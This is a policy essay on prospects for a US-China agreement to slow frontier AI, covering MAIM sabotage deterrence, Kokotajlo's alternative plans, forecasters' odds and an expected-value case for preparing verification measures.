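*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to restrain a rival without its consent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Knowing this should deter each country from trying.

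For the threat to work, a government has to notice the project in time, be able to damage it, and convince the rival that it would. The rival also has to understand that the sabotage is limited. These conditions would be hard to meet in a crisis over Taiwan, when an attack on a data centre could look like the start of a war. AI also improves gradually, so the two sides may disagree about when a project has become dangerous enough to attack.

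Kokotajlo's team has a "Plan B" in which the United States slows down a little and also holds China back. In his interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described methods ranging from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and military strikes. In the team's short scenario for this plan, negotiations fail because Washington won't let China verify what American companies are doing, and the conflict begins afterward.

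The threat of sabotage could help an agreement by giving both sides a reason to prefer limits and a way to enforce them. Plan A includes a provision for destroying data centres, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls "a version of MAIM". But without an agreement, a government that expects sabotage will want to bury its data centres, scatter them or keep their locations secret. Inspectors would then find it much harder to count the chips. MAIM is more likely to hinder a later agreement than to help one, unless both governments accept the threat as part of the deal.

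### "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible now. He proposes instead that each country make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and scientists from the two countries would meet to warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities.

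Some exchanges would also help the other side build stronger models, since knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to create it. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. He also thinks Americans could learn from China, which has required companies to register and test their models without dramatically slowing innovation.

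His approach doesn't depend on trust. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing recklessly. A Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk seriously may be lying, but several hours of technical questions would show whether anyone there had thought about it. The answers wouldn't prove that Beijing will act, but they would help American officials predict what it might do.

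Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough. He would refuse if China offered to do more on safety only in exchange for chips. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his idea and also want the two sides to exchange information without bargaining. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, for which the governments negotiated when and how to announce a policy each already preferred.

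This would make a later agreement easier, since each side would know more about the other's rules and their experts would already have met. But it can't produce a slowdown by itself, because each country does only what it would have done anyway, and many officials would accept a slowdown only if the other country slowed down too. The two countries would have to bargain at some point, and a rule against bargaining would make that harder.

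### What odds do people give?

The published estimates refer to quite different events, so comparing only the percentages is misleading. Several come from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of future events. Others come from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who compared several possible plans for AI. In one, "Plan D", American companies race as fast as they can.

| Who and when | Event | Chance |
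|---|---|---|
| Plan A's authors, July 2026 | Plan A or something like it happens | 5–20% |
| Kokotajlo, before the July letter | Plan A | 15% |
| Kokotajlo, after the letter | Plan A | 18% |
| Kokotajlo, before the letter | Plan D | 30% |
| Kokotajlo, after the letter | Plan D | 20% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 9% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | They sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030 | 5% |
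| Metaculus, July 2025 | Both are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | Both sign such a treaty | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |

Lawfare's host read out Kokotajlo's figures and linked the change to the Hugging Face break-in. But Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Kokotajlo as saying he changed them "largely in response to today's news", meaning the letter, and partly because of other evidence from the previous two months. He also called the figures guesses. The letter made him much less sure that the companies would race at full speed, but only slightly more hopeful about Plan A.

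The treaty in the last two rows could be much weaker than a slowdown, because an agreement to monitor AI would count even if it limited nothing. A country can also sign a treaty and never ratify it, which may explain part of the gap between those two rows, although opinions could have changed in the six months between them. Only 19 people had made the January 2025 forecast. The 5% forecast is lower than the 9% one despite its later deadline, probably because a formal treaty is harder to reach than an agreement.

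Each of these numbers depends partly on a guess about whether governments will prepare for an agreement, so none of them is the chance of an agreement if nobody prepares. Suppose the chance is 8% with preparation and 2% without it. Forecasters who think governments are as likely to prepare as not should answer 5%, which is too low if governments prepare and too high if they don't.

### When is preparation worth the cost?

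Preparing is worthwhile when the rise in the chance of an agreement, multiplied by what the agreement is worth, exceeds the cost:

(chance with preparation − chance without it) × value of an agreement > cost of preparing

Suppose that an agreement is worth 100 more than no agreement, and that preparing for one costs 3 and raises its chance from 2% to 8%. The rise of six percentage points is worth 6, so preparing has a net gain of 3.

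Governments should judge spending on preparation by how much it raises the chance of an agreement. If an agreement is worth 100 and preparation costs 3, raising the chance from 2% to 8% is worth the cost because it adds 6 in expected value. A pessimist might refuse to spend 3 because a 2% chance is worth only 2, but that 2% exists even without preparation. An optimist might cite a 60% chance as a reason to spend, even though spending would raise it only to 62%, which adds less than it costs.

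| Situation | Chance without preparing | Chance with it | Value of an agreement | Net gain after a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2% | 8% | 100 | 3 |
| Preparation hardly helps | 2% | 4% | 100 | −1 |
| An agreement is likely anyway | 60% | 62% | 100 | −1 |
| An agreement is worth less | 2% | 8% | 40 | −0.6 |
| An agreement would do harm | 2% | 8% | −50 | −6 |

The last row matters most politically. An official who thinks AI is safe enough and that a slowdown would mainly delay cures and economic growth should not want to make a slowdown more likely. Neither forecasts about China nor cheaper inspections will change that official's mind.

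The calculation should also include the risk, raised by R Street, that talks will drift into a bad deal. If preparing created a 6% chance of a one-sided agreement, and that agreement meant a loss of 50 for the country, the expected loss would be 3, which would cancel the net gain in the first row. This is a reason to keep control of the terms, for example by refusing any limit that inspectors can't check.

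The rise is the least certain number, because nobody has measured how much preparation would help. In the first row, it must be at least three points for the spending to pass the test. If an official thinks preparation has a one-in-three chance of producing the full six points and would otherwise do nothing, the expected rise is two points, so the spending fails.

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. If spending $5 billion raised the chance of an agreement by six percentage points, it would pay for itself if an agreement were worth more than about $83 billion. If it raised the chance by only one point, the agreement would have to be worth $500 billion. Someone who sees a serious risk of losing control of AI would easily value an agreement at either amount.

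Preparation can also make an agreement more valuable. If an agreement began today, data centres might have to stay switched off while engineers built monitored ones. Kokotajlo thinks this would take six to 18 months in a crash programme. With the equipment ready, existing data centres could keep serving customers. If the shutdown meant that an unprepared agreement were worth 70 instead of 100, the benefit of preparing would rise from 6 to 6.6 (8% of 100 minus 2% of 70).

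### Which steps pay off without a deal?

Steps that are useful even without an agreement are easier to justify. If a verification project costs 3 but brings benefits worth 2 at home, it has to raise the chance of agreement by only one percentage point to break even.

| Step | Use without an agreement | Use in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Tracing smuggled chips and auditing companies without exposing their secrets | Checking that both sides comply |
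| Incident channel | Preventing an accident from looking like an attack | Practice in honest reporting |
| Testing, disclosure and whistleblower rules at home | Helping regulators and the public see what companies are doing | Evidence for Beijing that American companies face rules |
| Government AI experts | Judging models and companies' safety claims | Negotiating and inspecting |
| Pausing all frontier training alone | Some time to repair models, at the risk of losing the lead | Shared restraint, if China follows |
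| Admitting Chinese inspectors | Very little | Proof that the United States is complying |
| Building data centres where China could destroy them | None, and a serious weakness | A penalty for breaking the deal |

The first four steps don't require China to limit anything, although the incident channel needs somebody in Beijing to answer. The last three depend on what China does in return, and a government should normally take them only as part of an exchange.

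A low chance of agreement is a good objection to steps of that kind. Suppose the United States stopped training first, and would gain 100 if China followed but lose 20 if it didn't. Stopping would be worthwhile only if the chance of China following were above about 17%. R Street's warning about one-sided restraint is therefore sound at the odds most forecasters give. If Kokotajlo is right that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, the loss might be only 5, and a chance of about 5% would be enough.

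Some steps are in between. Kokotajlo has suggested requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This would slow frontier AI development without stopping it, and Congress could impose it without waiting for China. Whether it makes sense for the United States to do this alone depends on how much of its lead the country would lose, which nobody knows well.

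### Forecasting failure and announcing it

An official can think that an agreement will probably fail and still prepare for one, just as a city can prepare for a flood that it doesn't expect this year. The forecast can help the official decide how much to spend preparing for each outcome. Announcing the forecast as policy is different because it may influence the people who will decide whether there is an agreement.

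When Bessent says in public that the Chinese won't pause, Chinese officials learn that Washington has no offer planned. American officials learn that nobody will appreciate their work on one, and companies have less reason to develop monitoring devices. If each side would slow down only when confident enough that the other would too, public pessimism can leave them too unsure to do so. In the earlier example, a statement that lowered the chance of agreement from 8% to 5% would reduce the expected benefit by 3, as much as all the preparation takes.

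Kokotajlo thinks the US government could encourage companies to invest in verification by telling them that it might one day require verification equipment in data centres. Telling them this would not commit the government to a requirement.

Even people who want an agreement can reinforce the idea that it has to come first. In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens until the two governments make a deal, and the researcher Richard Ngo criticised it for thereby strengthening a harmful story about a race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "maybe he's right". His team had started from the race because policymakers in Washington already thought in those terms. But Axios quoted him as saying it was still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

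Governments shouldn't pretend to be hopeful either. If Washington announced that a deal was close when it wasn't, companies and allies might hold back too early, which is the one-sided restraint that sceptics fear. Refusing to pause can also be a bargaining tactic, but only if the other side believes that some offer would change the answer, and saying "we can't pause" gives them no reason to think so.

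An American president could be honest about the odds and still leave room for an agreement. He could say that he doesn't expect China to accept a slowdown and won't stop American companies unilaterally, but that he would accept a limit on the largest training runs if inspectors could check both countries. The United States would give up nothing by making this offer if China refused it.
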